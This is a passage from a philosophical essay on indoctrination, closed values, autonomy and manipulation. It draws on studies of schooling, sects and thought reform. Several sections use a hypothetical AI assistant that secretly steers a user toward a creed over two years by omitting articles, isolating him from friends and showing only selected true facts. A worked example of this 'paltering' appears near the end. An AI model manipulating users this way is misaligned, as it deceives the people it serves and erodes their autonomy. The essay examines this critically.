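The teaching had the largest effect in districts that had voted for anti-Semitic parties before 1914, where children were likely to hear the same thing at home. So the regime was better at strengthening an existing prejudice than at creating a new one. Schools seem to have mattered more than radio or cinema. The surveys recorded what people thought of Jews, but not whether they would listen to anyone who disagreed, so some of the 10% may have been open to argument.

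China provides a cleaner test because it changed its textbooks at different times in different provinces. Between 2004 and 2010, the government introduced a new high-school politics course intended to give pupils "a correct worldview". *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University students, some of whom had used the old books and some the new. Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought China was more democratic and were more wary of free markets.

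Cantoni and colleagues estimated what share of the students who would not otherwise have held the government's desired view were persuaded by the new textbooks. The median across all their questions was 8%, but the share was above 20% on more than a quarter of them. Earlier research had put the same figure for the American channel Fox News at 3% to 8%. On the environment, the students moved away from the government's position, and the new course had no detectable effect on their political activity.

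Both groups had studied from official textbooks, so the eight per cent figure measures only what the new ones added and may understate the full effect of three years of compulsory lessons. The new textbooks evidently influenced the students even though they knew the Party had helped shape the content and they could look things up online.

Attitudes can also outlast the state that encouraged them. Alesina and Fuchs Schuendeln (2005) found in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* that after reunification East Germans wanted more redistribution and state intervention than West Germans, particularly if they were older and had spent longer under communism. Alesina and Fuchs Schuendeln calculated that the difference would take one or two generations to disappear. That now looks optimistic, because in survey data from 2017 East Germans still wanted the state to do more, and on most questions the gap had hardly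 narrowed since 2002. Even people born after reunification leaned the same way if their parents had lived in the East.

The views people grow up with can last even when they are free to change them. An East German who changes his mind about unemployment benefits doesn't have to fear losing his family, and there are good arguments on both sides. People often keep the outlook they grew up with simply because nothing gives them much reason to drop it.

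### Sects and prison camps

In the 1970s, many parents in Britain and America believed that the Unification Church, whose members newspapers called Moonies, was brainwashing their children. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied the church's workshops in the London area. Her surveys covered 1,621 people who had applied to attend, according to BRIN, a British database of religious statistics. She later reviewed competing theories of conversion in *Religious Movements* (1986).

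Members of the Unification Church stayed with each workshop guest constantly and paid them compliments. One told the sociologist Eileen Barker that she had a beautiful nose. According to a review of her book in The Spectator (1984), 10% of those who volunteered for a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later. This was not mind control, because it failed on 96% of volunteers. Opponents of the church could reasonably reply that 4% is a lot for one weekend, considering that these people gave up their jobs and homes.

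The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found much the same in an American study, *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), which followed people through a 21-day series of workshops. After the first two days, 71% had left, and 9% eventually joined. Those who joined believed the church's teachings no more strongly than those who dropped out late, and felt no closer to the group, but they had weaker ties to people outside it. If that is typical, friends and family did more than disbelief to keep the others from joining.

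The idea of brainwashing came from China, where the communists had tried to remake prisoners' opinions by combining confinement with long periods of study, criticism and confession, a process they called thought reform. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton described people he had interviewed in Hong Kong after their release. He sorted the Westerners among them into the obviously confused, the apparent converts and the apparent resisters. The word "apparent" is important because a prisoner may confess every day without believing any of it, or hold out while being more shaken than he looks.

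Chinese captors used a less intense version of thought reform on American prisoners in the Korean War. About 4,400 prisoners came home and 21 refused, roughly one in 200, and most of the 21 later returned. The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed prisoners on their release and found that many had collaborated in some way but few had become communists. For *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), he looked for American civilians who had been through the full process and had supposedly come out "brainwashed", and he interviewed some of them three to five years later. He chose the most extreme cases, so these interviews can't show how often thought reform worked.

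Captors who control a person's food, sleep and company can evidently make him do almost anything, but few of these men still believed what their captors had taught them once they got home. Some later writers argued that sects had found a psychological substitute for force that worked even better. Richardson, in *A Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About New Religious Movements*, replies that this theory suited those who promoted it, including members' parents, therapists and the leaders of rival religious groups. The workshop figures support his doubts about the theory.

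### Old methods and new ones

The table compares these methods with persuasive AI and with the direct editing of digital minds, which doesn't yet exist.

| | Ordinary indoctrination | Persuasive AI | Editing a digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | Days or years of other people's time | Low once the system exists | Almost nothing after the first copy |
| Fit to the individual | Close in a family, loose in a classroom | Potentially close, with small benefits so far | Very close, if the editor can experiment on copies |
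| Secrecy | Usually low | High, since each user has private conversations | Possibly complete |
| Dependence on isolation | High in sects and prisons, lower in schools | Probably low | None |
| Consent | Impossible for young children, partial for recruits | To using the product, but not to a hidden purpose | Possible, but the editor may not need it |
| Precision | Poor | Fair for single opinions, unknown for values | Potentially exact |
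| Reversibility | Slow and often partial | Most effects fade within months | Easy with a saved copy, if anyone wants to |
| Survival across generations | Partial, through parents and schools | Unknown, though the same system could teach the children | Exact, through copying |

The biggest practical difference may be how much human labor persuasion takes. If each workshop guest took up 30 hours of one member's time, the Unification Church spent about 750 hours for every full-time member it still had two years later. A group that needs that much time per recruit can't recruit a whole country. An AI could give the same attention to a million people at once, so even a method that failed on 96% of them might be worth using.

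Older methods also need a physical setting. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, Lifton's list of the features of totalist groups begins with "milieu control", or control of what people see, hear and say to one another. That took a prison, a commune or a village. The user of the AI assistant lives in an ordinary town and can talk to anyone he likes, but he relies on the assistant to tell him who is worth talking to. His neighbours see nothing odd, whereas a parent in 1978 could see that her son had moved in with the Moonies.

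Ordinary indoctrination can be imprecise. The Chinese government had some of the most capable planners in the world, yet it shifted students' views on the environment in the opposite direction from the one it intended. Nazi indoctrination depended on existing prejudices. Current AI can target a chosen opinion, such as support for a particular tax, but no one has shown that it can target a chosen value.

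A change to a mind can be reversible and still never be reversed. Editing would in one sense be the most reversible method, because anyone with a saved copy could restore the earlier mind completely, which nobody can do for a woman of sixty who grew up in a sect. But the woman may still want to leave the sect, whereas the edited mind may not want to be restored, and the person who made the edit may also hold the saved copy.

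### Why the exit rate matters

The exit rate is the share of people with closed values who give them up in a given period. The Unification Church's exit rate was very high. If 10% of guests joined and 4% of guests were still members after two years, about 37% of the remaining joiners left each year.

In the earlier illustration, 1% of a country's open-minded people closed their minds each year and 3% of the closed-minded reopened theirs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% reopen them instead. The closed-minded share of the population rises until as many people reopen their minds each year as close them. If *e* is the rate of closing and *x* the rate of reopening, that share is *e* / (*e* + *x*), which here is 1/6, or about 17%.

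If the exit rate falls to 0.1% and nothing else changes, the closed share settles at 1/1.1, or about 91%, even though nobody has become better at recruiting. Reaching 91% through recruitment alone, with 5% still leaving each year, would require converting half of the country's open-minded people every year.

Only the ratio of the two rates affects where the share settles, so halving the exit rate has the same effect as doubling the entry rate. Either change would raise the share from 17% to 29%. But people resist strangers who try to convert them, which limits how far the entry rate can rise, while nothing in principle stops the exit rate from falling close to zero.

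Weak persuasion could therefore matter a great deal if it mainly stopped people from leaving. A member already inclined to stay may need only a reasonable answer to his latest doubt, and some company on an evening when he might otherwise have called a relative outside the sect. Galanter's finding about outside ties suggests that the company could matter more than the answer. A sect can't have a patient elder available at all hours for every wavering member, but it could give each of them a chatbot.

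The 91% is less alarming for two reasons. The closed share would grow slowly, taking about fifty years to rise from 17% to 48%. Cutting the exit rate to a fiftieth is also far beyond anything present AI has done, and in experiments so far, AI has been better at loosening opinions than at strengthening them.

The second is death, which the calculation leaves out. If people live for 80 years and every child starts out open-minded, deaths remove about 1.25% of the closed group each year, and the closed share settles at about 43%. It reaches 91% only if closed parents always have closed children. East German families passed on only some of their attitudes to children who had never lived under communism. A technology that copied values exactly from parent to child, or that let closed-minded people live indefinitely, would remove this limit, which has applied to every regime so far.

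### Isn't all upbringing like this?

Children don't choose the values they are first taught. In 1937, the Catholic educator W. I. McGucken pointed out that schools indoctrinate children with the multiplication table and love of country without anyone objecting, so he saw no need to apologise for doing the same with religion. Philosophers call a more general version of this point the paradox of indoctrination. Ranalli explains that schools want pupils to hold their beliefs for good reasons, but pupils must first accept some principles of reasoning that they are in no position to judge. Lopez concludes that education requires some indoctrination. On this view, a technology that instils values only does faster and more thoroughly what parents already do.

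The objection is right that giving people values without their consent isn't wrong in itself. If it were, nobody could raise a child without doing wrong. A critic of mind-influence technology therefore needs a different complaint, and the obvious one is about whether people can examine those values later. The philosopher Thomas Green, whose work Lang discusses, thought it fine to make a toddler believe that hot stoves are dangerous without giving reasons, provided that the reasons could come later. When she is older, she can learn how burns happen and use a stove herself. Similarly, someone who grew up loving her country can read its history and decide how much of that love it deserves. Her upbringing has given her a starting point she can revise, unless it has made her unable or unwilling to question it, in which case she keeps her parents' mistakes for life.

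Defenders of the objection can rightly answer that exit rates run smoothly from 37% to 5% to 0.1%, with no point where something new begins. An AI that made people somewhat less likely to leave a creed would therefore differ only in degree from a strict school. But a difference of degree can still determine whether a small minority of a country or nearly all of it has closed values. And an exit rate of zero does differ in kind, because none of the people affected will ever correct the mistake.

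Whether an influence passes the test does not depend on whether it uses new technology. The closed community in the third case fails, although it uses nothing more advanced than songs and the threat of losing one's family. An AI tutor that gave a pupil the best case against her own opinions would pass easily, as would the conversations that talked people out of conspiracy theories.

Traditional indoctrination has always left people some means of escape. A child can keep her doubts to herself, and she may later meet people with other views. Her own children will differ from her a little. Failing that, outsiders may intervene, as the Allied armies did after twelve years of Nazi rule. On the evidence so far, present AI is closer to a persuasive teacher than to anything new. It leaves these means of escape mostly in place, whereas technology that edited minds directly could remove private doubts.

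## Does a person with closed values lose autonomy?

Someone with no private doubts no longer has any inner conflict. One well-known view of autonomy would count her as fully self-governing, but on other views she has stopped governing her life, because nothing she thinks can now change the values that guide it.

The user, the believer and the child hold the same creed but came to it in different ways. Philosophers have mostly tested for autonomy by asking whether people approve of their own desires, how they came by their values, whether they can respond to reasons, or how they relate to other people. These tests give different results for the three cases, and only some count the loss of value reflection as a loss.

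### Approving of one's own desires

In 1971, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want the craving not to decide what she does. He called the craving a first-order desire and her wish about it a second-order desire. On his account, a person acts freely if the desire that moves her is the one she wants to act on. He later added that she must identify with that desire wholeheartedly, without ambivalence. By this test, the reluctant smoker does not smoke freely, but a smoker who loves smoking and is glad that she does smokes freely even if she could never give up.

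Frankfurt also required that a person could have acted on a different desire before he would call her will free. The contented smoker lacks this ability, and the believer may lack it too. But a desire can be someone's own even if she couldn't have acted on a different one, and what matters for autonomy is that the desire is her own.

All three people pass Frankfurt's test. The user wants to live by the creed and is glad he wants to, the believer made an effort to keep believing, and the child, now grown, would hate to feel otherwise. Closing people's values even makes the test easier to pass, since doubts are what usually keep people from being wholehearted.

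That result is suspicious because interfering with people more thoroughly can make them seem more autonomous. Suppose a tobacco company had a device that made people crave cigarettes. Its victims would resent the craving and so, by Frankfurt's test, would not be autonomous when they smoked. If the company changed the device so that it also made them approve of the craving, they would pass the test.

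*Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) adapts a grimmer story from the philosopher Alfred Mele. While a kind woman sleeps, psychologists erase her values and replace them with those of a man who tortures animals. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, George. Her memory is intact, so this surprises her. But the desire fits her new values perfectly, she decides she has finally seen the truth about morality, and she kills him. She wanted to act on that desire, so Frankfurt has to say she acted freely.

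Writing in 2002, Frankfurt accepted that if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, that person is responsible for what she then does with it. He thought it made no difference how she came by her desires, as long as they fit together reasonably well, because causes outside our control shape everybody.

Cyr defends him using a science-fiction story by Greg Egan. The narrator, Mark, has brain damage that leaves him unable to enjoy anything, until a doctor gives him an artificial network based on the brains of 4,000 dead men. Using software that adjusts his tastes, Mark makes himself fall in love with a customer in the bookshop where he works. He worries that the choice wasn't really his. Later he reflects that his parents and millions of ancestors were already in his head, so 4,000 more men make little difference. Cyr agrees, arguing that everyone starts with a character they had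 no control over, and if that ruled out freedom, nobody could ever become free.

This is a good reason not to demand that people control where their values came from, but it is a weaker defence of what the psychologists did. Nobody chooses a first language either, but a surgeon who secretly replaced a man's English with Finnish would still have taken something from him. Mark can also still adjust what he cares about, which people with closed values cannot do. When his girlfriend leaves him, he could switch off his grief but decides not to.

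Gerald Dworkin, another American philosopher, kept the idea of endorsement but tried to exclude cases like the kind woman's. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order ones. He added the condition that other people must not have subverted this reflection. The believer meets this condition and the user does not. The child is harder to judge, because her teachers both helped to create her ability to reflect and limited it.

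Dworkin's account still has a gap where a person's highest values are concerned. The believer can examine her taste for wine against her creed and give up wine, and she may be better at this than most people. But she has no higher value against which to examine the creed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that people seem able to step back from any of their attitudes, even the highest, so it is hard to say where endorsement should stop. For someone with closed values, it stops at the creed only because she can't step back any further, which hardly gives the creed more authority.

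### How the values arose

Mele's best-known example concerns two philosophers, Ann and Beth. *The Parallel Manipulation Argument* describes Ann as exceptionally industrious and Beth as just as talented, but Beth enjoys other things more, so she does less teaching and research. In Mele's original, their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. He hires brainwashers who, without Beth's knowledge, erase the values that compete with her work and give her Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and is just as glad to be that kind of person. Mele thinks Ann's devotion is autonomous and Beth's isn't. Since the two women now have the same values and approve of them equally, the difference must lie in their histories.

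In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele tried to say what was wrong with Beth's history. Roughly, a person does not hold a value autonomously if all of these are true:

- She acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life.
- As a result, she can't shed it. Mele calls a value unsheddable over a period if the person can neither get rid of it nor weaken it much in that time.
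- She didn't arrange the bypassing herself.
- She has never had any values that would lead her to identify with it, apart from others that somebody implanted in the same way.

The believer is autonomous by this standard. Her conviction is as hard to shed as a conviction could be, but she already had the faith and chose to make it that way herself.

The user's case is less clear. The brainwashers gave Beth nothing to think about, whereas the assistant gave the user articles and explanations, and he did think about them. He keeps his autonomy if an influence bypasses his judgement only when it leaves him nothing to judge, but he has lost it if slanting his evidence for two years also counts as bypassing his judgement.

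The child was still acquiring the capacities that adults use to control their mental lives, so there was little to bypass. Some philosophers would therefore apply a historical condition only to people who already have developed values, and judge children's first values some other way.

John Christman, another defender of the historical approach, asks how the person himself would judge his history. Mele (2020), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's original conditions. A person is autonomous about a desire if he paid attention to its development and didn't resist, or wouldn't have resisted had he paid attention. His lack of resistance can't be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and his reflection must be at least minimally rational. The user plainly doesn't meet these conditions, since he would have refused if someone had shown him where things were going.

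Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, asks instead how a person would react if she learned how she came to have a trait. She is not autonomous about the trait if she would then feel deeply alienated from it, which means that she would want to reject it and resist its effects. He imagines a revolutionary who is devoted to her cause only because kidnappers once tortured her, which she has forgotten. If she would disavow the cause on finding out, her devotion isn't autonomous. Disliking how she came to have the trait is not enough, because someone can think that her parents were too strict and still be content with how she turned out.

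#### When the creed blocks the test

Suppose a former engineer at the company shows the user which articles the assistant left out and which friends it stopped reminding him to answer. The next morning the user says he is grateful, because without the assistant he might never have found the truth. He feels no alienation, so he seems to pass the test. But his creed teaches that doubt is a moral failing, and he would probably have said the same about almost any way of coming to believe it.

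The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes a similar objection that Paul Benson raised to Christman's earlier version. His example was a successful eighteen-year-old student who feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and who spends a lot of time and money trying to get it. She has absorbed the fashion industry's standards so deeply that she probably wouldn't have resisted them even if she had noticed it happening.

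Christman answers that the imagined reflection doesn't count if something distorts it in a way that guarantees a particular result. His examples include drugs, torture and an education that severely limits people's chances to raise questions. A ban on doubt can have the same effect, so we should ask how the user would feel without the ban.

The answer then depends on how much else we remove. If we remove the whole creed, we are asking the man he was two years ago, who would certainly object. But many people who changed their minds for good reasons would also have appalled their earlier selves. Christman wants people to reflect on their traits piecemeal, which suggests removing only the ban on doubt. The user would keep the creed's other teachings but would be free to object to how he acquired them. Most people are furious when they discover that an adviser has deceived them for two years,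 and he probably would be too. If he still didn't object, we could fairly call the creed his own.

The believer already knows her history, so she passes the test. The child's result would depend on the child. Without the ban on doubt, one woman might look back on her schooling and feel cheated, while her sister might be grateful for it. An outsider could hardly tell which sister would feel which way. People who left can best describe how that upbringing looks from a distance, but they are also the most likely to have hated it.

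The Stanford Encyclopedia's general entry on autonomy raises a deeper difficulty. It is very hard to separate good reflection from distorted reflection without relying on the idea of autonomy one is trying to explain. Christman mentions education that keeps people from reaching "minimally independent conclusions", and independence is close to what needs explaining. He could avoid the circle by asking only whether the result of the reflection was fixed in advance. If the user would be equally content to learn that his creed came from an angel or from a drunk programmer, his contentment is no evidence that the creed is his own.

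A person's history may also matter only because of its effects on her. Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* describes a dispute about why victims of brainwashing seem unfree. Some philosophers think it is because the victims lack ultimate control over their actions, which would be true of everyone if earlier causes determine all that we do. Many others think it is because brainwashing has damaged the victims' capacities. If the damage is what matters, doing it to herself does not make the believer more autonomous than the user.

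### Being able to respond to reasons

Susan Wolf thinks that people are free only if they are currently able to recognise what they have reason to do, including what is morally right, and to act on it. Her example is JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, who grows up admiring his father and comes to share his values completely. Wolf thinks he is neither free nor morally responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to tell right from wrong.

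In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza divided the ability to respond to reasons into two parts. The book is about moral responsibility, but many writers on autonomy draw on it. The process that leads a person to act must be receptive to reasons, so that she would recognise them in a regular and intelligible way. It must also be at least weakly reactive to them, meaning that in at least one possible situation she would have a good reason to act differently and would act on it.

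Suppose the believer takes the bus to a service every Friday. She would stay at home if the road flooded, but she would still go if she learned that her teacher had forged the scriptures. She responds to reasons about how to live by the creed, but not to reasons against living by it. Her decision to take the bus is therefore autonomous in a way that her faith no longer is.

So closure on one subject narrows this kind of autonomy without destroying it, and how much depends on the subject. A family that won't question its grudge against the neighbours loses little if the grudge affects only whom they greet in the street. A woman loses more if her creed settles whom she marries and how she raises her children, because those choices are much of what she would want autonomy for. The philosopher Diana Meyers argues that an oppressive upbringing can leave someone good at everyday decisions but hamper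 her in major ones, such as whether to become a mother. The grown child might likewise run a farm shrewdly and win arguments with the bank without ever having considered leaving.

Oddly, a person whose closed value is a good one can fully meet Wolf's standard. A woman with a closed mind about kindness may still see why cruelty is wrong and act accordingly, which is all the ability Wolf requires. Fischer and Ravizza would consider her ability incomplete if she couldn't recognise a case in which kindness would do more harm than good.

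Many philosophers object that people can govern their own lives badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because he wrongly believes she is unfaithful. Even if he was too jealous to take in any evidence of her innocence, the killing still seems to be his own act. Similarly, JoJo's cruelty might be his own even if his childhood excuses it. Defenders of these accounts can reply that they require only the ability to respond to reasons, and that autonomous people often fail to use it. That reply works if Othello was careless, but not if he couldn't have seen the truth.

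Another group of accounts, to which both Christman and Mele have contributed, avoids the problem by requiring less. A person must be able to evaluate her motives against her other beliefs and desires, and to change them if they don't hold up. Her values don't have to be correct. But if her education had left her unable to question her own attitudes, her "programmers" would be governing her. The believer could therefore satisfy Christman's and Mele's conditions about history and still fail this one.

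A defender of the creed could argue that the user passes, because he believes that doubt is wicked and reasons correctly from that belief when he refuses to reconsider. He is excluded only if the ability has to extend to the creed itself. The woman with value A, discussed earlier, refused to reflect because she expected reflection to mislead her, but she could change her mind if she found out that her fear was mistaken. The believer can't do this after her procedure. The user probably falls somewhere between the two women, since guilt makes it hard but not impossible for him to reconsider.

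Critics also say that this ideal overrates reflection. Christman describes someone who announces at breakfast that she has been reflecting on whether she values her relationship. Her partner may be badly shaken, even if she has decided that she values it more than ever. But people can have the ability to reconsider their values without using it often. A couple who have never questioned whether to stay together could still do so if one of them became violent.

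### Power, and answering to other people

Marina Oshana thinks autonomy requires real power over the important parts of one's life, so a person's psychology alone can't settle whether she is autonomous. Her example is a woman living under the Taliban who can't support herself, has no legal custody of her children and can't travel without a male relative. Even if she approves of the arrangement, her life goes as she wants only because other people allow it to. Joseph Raz similarly held that autonomy requires an adequate range of options. Natalie Stoljar applies his idea to women whose only feasible lives are those of a nun or a wife.

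The child clearly fails on these accounts, since she would lose her family if she left. If the elders let people who had left come home for holidays, she would have far more of the power that Oshana cares about, even if she still thought doubt was a sin. The believer faces no pressure from anyone. Oshana says that a newly released prisoner can be autonomous even if he would rather go back to prison, and presumably someone who wishes never to think again can be autonomous too. The user can cancel his subscription whenever he likes, but whoever controls the assistant has a good deal of power over his life without his knowing it. Oshana also requires rational competence, so the two adults might fail on that ground, but then they would fail because they had lost their capacities.

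On other accounts, some values can't be held autonomously because of their content. Thomas Hill describes a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job, and hardly forms any interests of her own. Hill thinks that she fails to respect herself as a moral equal, and that this is a failure of autonomy. Someone who took this approach could hold that people never accept a ban on doubt autonomously, whether they learned it at school or chose it as adults.

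Andrea Westlund's account of autonomy gives other people a role without ruling out any particular values. In her view, a person governs herself only if she holds herself answerable for the commitments she acts on, which means feeling that she owes a response to legitimate questions about them. Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, adds that skill at arguing is not enough. A deeply deferential wife may be able to defend the way she lives and still treat every question about it as one for her husband. Answerability also requires enough humility to accept that a commitment may turn out to be indefensible. A person without that humility is in the grip of his values instead of governing himself by them.

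Westlund compares two women who both accept a subordinate place in a fundamentalist religion. One is ready to engage with other people's criticisms, even if they never convince her. The other isn't, and Westlund counts only the first as autonomous.

The believer may answer every question politely, but she is not answerable, because she can no longer accept that she might be wrong. Neither is the user, if he treats a friend's question as a temptation to resist. The grown child is not answerable for the same reason, but not everyone from an isolated place is like this. A woman from a remote village who has never met a critic, but would listen to one with interest, is answerable even though nobody has challenged her. Westlund thinks most of us hold some of our deepest values in this way.

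#### The charge of disrespect

Critics object that such accounts deny autonomy to devout and deferential people who know what they are doing. Westlund herself thinks this is a problem for Oshana's view. If a woman freely accepts a subordinate position, it seems disrespectful to say the position alone shows that she doesn't govern herself. Meyers adds that some people thrive on defying the rules around them, which suggests that autonomy can survive severe constraints. Humphries (2025) notes in *Defending Relational Autonomy* that people often think accounts like Oshana's are especially open to the charge of paternalism.

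Defenders can reply that saying someone lacks autonomy isn't in itself disrespectful. In a symposium by Benson, Christman and colleagues (2011), James Rocha suggests that we should respect people for their capability for autonomy, whether or not they have achieved it. We respect a patient in a coma, even though doctors have to decide about surgery without asking him.

Westlund's account also counts many more devout people as autonomous than the complaint suggests. A nun who has vowed obedience is autonomous if she would treat a hard question about her vow as one she ought to answer, and many nuns would. Nonreligious people can fail this test too, such as an investor who is certain of his theory and laughs at anyone who questions it.

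Rocha makes the opposite objection, that Westlund counts too many people as autonomous. His example is a comedy-sketch character, a blind white supremacist who doesn't know that he is black and has written many books defending his views. Rocha thinks Westlund would have to call him autonomous even after he learns the truth, since he can still defend his values against any critic. Westlund replies that the character isn't answerable, because he is too confident in his arguments to entertain the possibility that he is mistaken. That seems right. Another objection, from Stoljar's *Answerability* (2018), is that answerability may be enough for moral responsibility but isn't enough for autonomy.

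In the same symposium, Christman asks why the critics have to be people. If the purpose is to check that someone has thought through her commitments, a cleverly programmed machine could ask the questions just as well. It could, but the user's assistant might also question him about the creed every evening and always call his answers excellent, while he ignores the same questions from his brother.

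### Comparing the verdicts

The table gives each account's most likely answer to whether the three people hold their creed autonomously. The last column shows whether the account treats the loss of value reflection as a loss of autonomy in itself, even if nobody deceived or pressured the person and the values are good.

| Account | User | Believer | Child, once grown | Is lost reflection a loss in itself? |
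|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: wholehearted approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dworkin: approval that nobody has subverted | No | Yes | Doubtful | Not for the highest values |
| Mele: no uninvited bypassing | Disputed | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Christman: no alienation from the history | Probably not | Yes | Varies | No |
| Wolf: able to see and do what is right | No, if the creed is wrong | No, if the creed is wrong | No, if the creed is wrong | No |
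| Fischer and Ravizza: responsive to reasons | Probably not | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Able to question one's own attitudes | Probably not | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Oshana: real power over one's life | Disputed | Probably | No | No |
| Westlund: answerable to others | No | No | No, unless merely unchallenged | Yes |

The accounts agree most about the user and the child. Only Frankfurt's clearly counts either as autonomous, and the problem of implanted approval is a strong reason to doubt his verdict. The accounts disagree about the believer. Her autonomy is high if it depends on how she came by her values or on whether anyone else controls her, but low if it depends on what she can still do with those values.

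Some of these accounts would give much less reason to object if the user's assistant had been open about its aims, or if the child's family had promised to keep in touch, even though the creed would be just as closed. The loss of autonomy would be the same only on the accounts that require responsiveness to reasons, the ability to question one's own attitudes, or answerability to others. Anyone who thinks the believer has given up some of her autonomy therefore needs one of these accounts or a similar one.

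Catriona Mackenzie has suggested that autonomy has several dimensions, including having real opportunities, having the skills to run one's life, and regarding oneself as entitled to do so. If she is right, some of these disagreements are about different dimensions, which a person can lose separately. The believer could have been fully autonomous when she chose her procedure and less so ever since, because a free choice can leave a person with fewer options.

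## When is changing someone's values manipulation?

The believer may have lost autonomy without being manipulated, and a clumsy manipulator may annoy his target without making them any less autonomous. So to judge the user's assistant, we also have to look at what it did to him. Good teachers also change what their pupils care about, and the pupils are often right to be grateful.

Philosophers disagree about when changing someone's values is manipulation. In 2025, Robert Noggle and Shlomo Cohen published rival books on manipulation within months of each other. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies announced two special issues in which Noggle, Cohen and four other authors would debate the subject, with the first scheduled for September 2026.

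### What makes influence manipulative?

One idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. A message that flashed by too quickly to notice would do this if it made cinema audiences buy Coke. Real subliminal advertising is probably much weaker, and most manipulation doesn't work this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. The parent knows what is going on, thinks about it, and gives in. If we counted every non-rational influence as manipulation, the nagging would qualify, but so would dressing up for a job interview.

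In 2025, Massimo Renzo proposed a version that better fits chatbots that persuade by argument. In his view, a manipulator exploits the target's reasoning by deliberately interfering with her efforts to respond to the reasons she has.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's weaknesses to steer their decisions. One of their cases is a leaked Facebook document from 2017 that, according to an Australian newspaper, described how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as 14 at moments when they felt like failures. Facebook called the newspaper's report misleading. If advertisers did this, the definition fits well, since a teenager would not know why the advertisement had appeared at that moment.

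Susser and colleagues think influence is manipulative when people are unaware of it, whether or not they choose well. Suppose a man loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of him are tempting him openly, so they aren't manipulating him. Other friends know that he worries about his weight, and they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will come across them. He stays sober and agrees that this is better, but these friends have manipulated him because he didn't know they were influencing him.

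This account has trouble with open pressure. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows an example from Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels out of guilt. She may know what he is doing. Klenk also objects that if manipulation must stay hidden, a car salesman's flattery stops being manipulation as soon as the customer sees through it. Susser and colleagues can fairly answer that the salesman tried to manipulate the customer and failed. But that answer doesn't cover Janice's father, because he succeeded.

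Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to those states, such as that beliefs should be true and emotions should suit the situation. Iago does this to Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. Nagging and emotional blackmail fit this account less well, because a parent nagged into buying a phone may have no false belief or misplaced feeling. Noggle's 2025 book therefore adds a second kind of mistake, acting against one's own better judgement, which he thinks is how pressure works.

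Whether influence counts as manipulation also depends on whose standards we use. Noggle used the influencer's own, as Werner (2024) explains in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. The adults in the third case believe that doubt is a sin and that a doubting child ought to feel guilty, so on this account they aren't manipulating her. Other philosophers use objective standards, but then we have to decide whether the creed is mistaken before we can say whether anyone manipulated her into it.

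Klenk thinks manipulators are indifferent to reasons. More exactly, someone manipulates a person if

- they aim to get that person to do, think or feel something by some method, and
- they disregard whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for it.

A manipulator would have chosen the same method even if that method had revealed no reasons. Klenk first called this "careless" influence. *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that Klenk dropped the word because it suggested laziness, when many manipulators plan carefully. The account easily handles the cases of Janice's father and of software that tests thousands of screen designs and keeps whichever sells most. A harder case is a mother who gets her toddler into his coat by pretending it is a race. Klenk accepts that parents like her are manipulating their children and adds that this is often permissible, but most people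 use the word only for something at least a little wrong.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used to define manipulation as influence that doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. That definition covers a website's countdown clock that hurries people into booking a hotel. But it also covers shouting "Duck!", and Klenk objects that many influences make no attempt to engage reflection and still aren't manipulative. In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) instead describes manipulation as influence that doesn't respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This is an improvement, because you can shout "Duck!" at someone while respecting them, but applying it depends heavily on what respect requires.

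### An assistant that never lies

Suppose instead that the assistant in the first case tells the user nothing false. It searches millions of true statements and arguments that seem sound, predicts how each would affect him, and shows him the ones it expects to bring him closer to the creed. After two years he believes that doubt is a moral failing.

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls misleading people with true statements "paltering". It can work on someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose such a user starts out 5% sure that the creed's founder was honest, and there are 1,000 relevant, independent facts. Half of them are each 1.2 times as likely if the founder was honest, and the other half are each 1.2 times as likely if he was a fraud. A user who saw all of them would still be 5% sure. But if the assistant shows the user only 20 of the facts that favour honesty,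 the user's odds rise by a factor of 1.2²⁰, or about 38, and he ends up about 67% sure.

His mistake is to treat the 20 facts as a fair sample. If he knew how the assistant had picked them, he should hardly change his mind, because it could have found 20 favourable facts about an honest person or a fraud. Knowing how they were picked would help him less if they were arguments, since a good argument is equally good however it was picked. But a large enough search will also turn up bad arguments whose flaws he can't spot.

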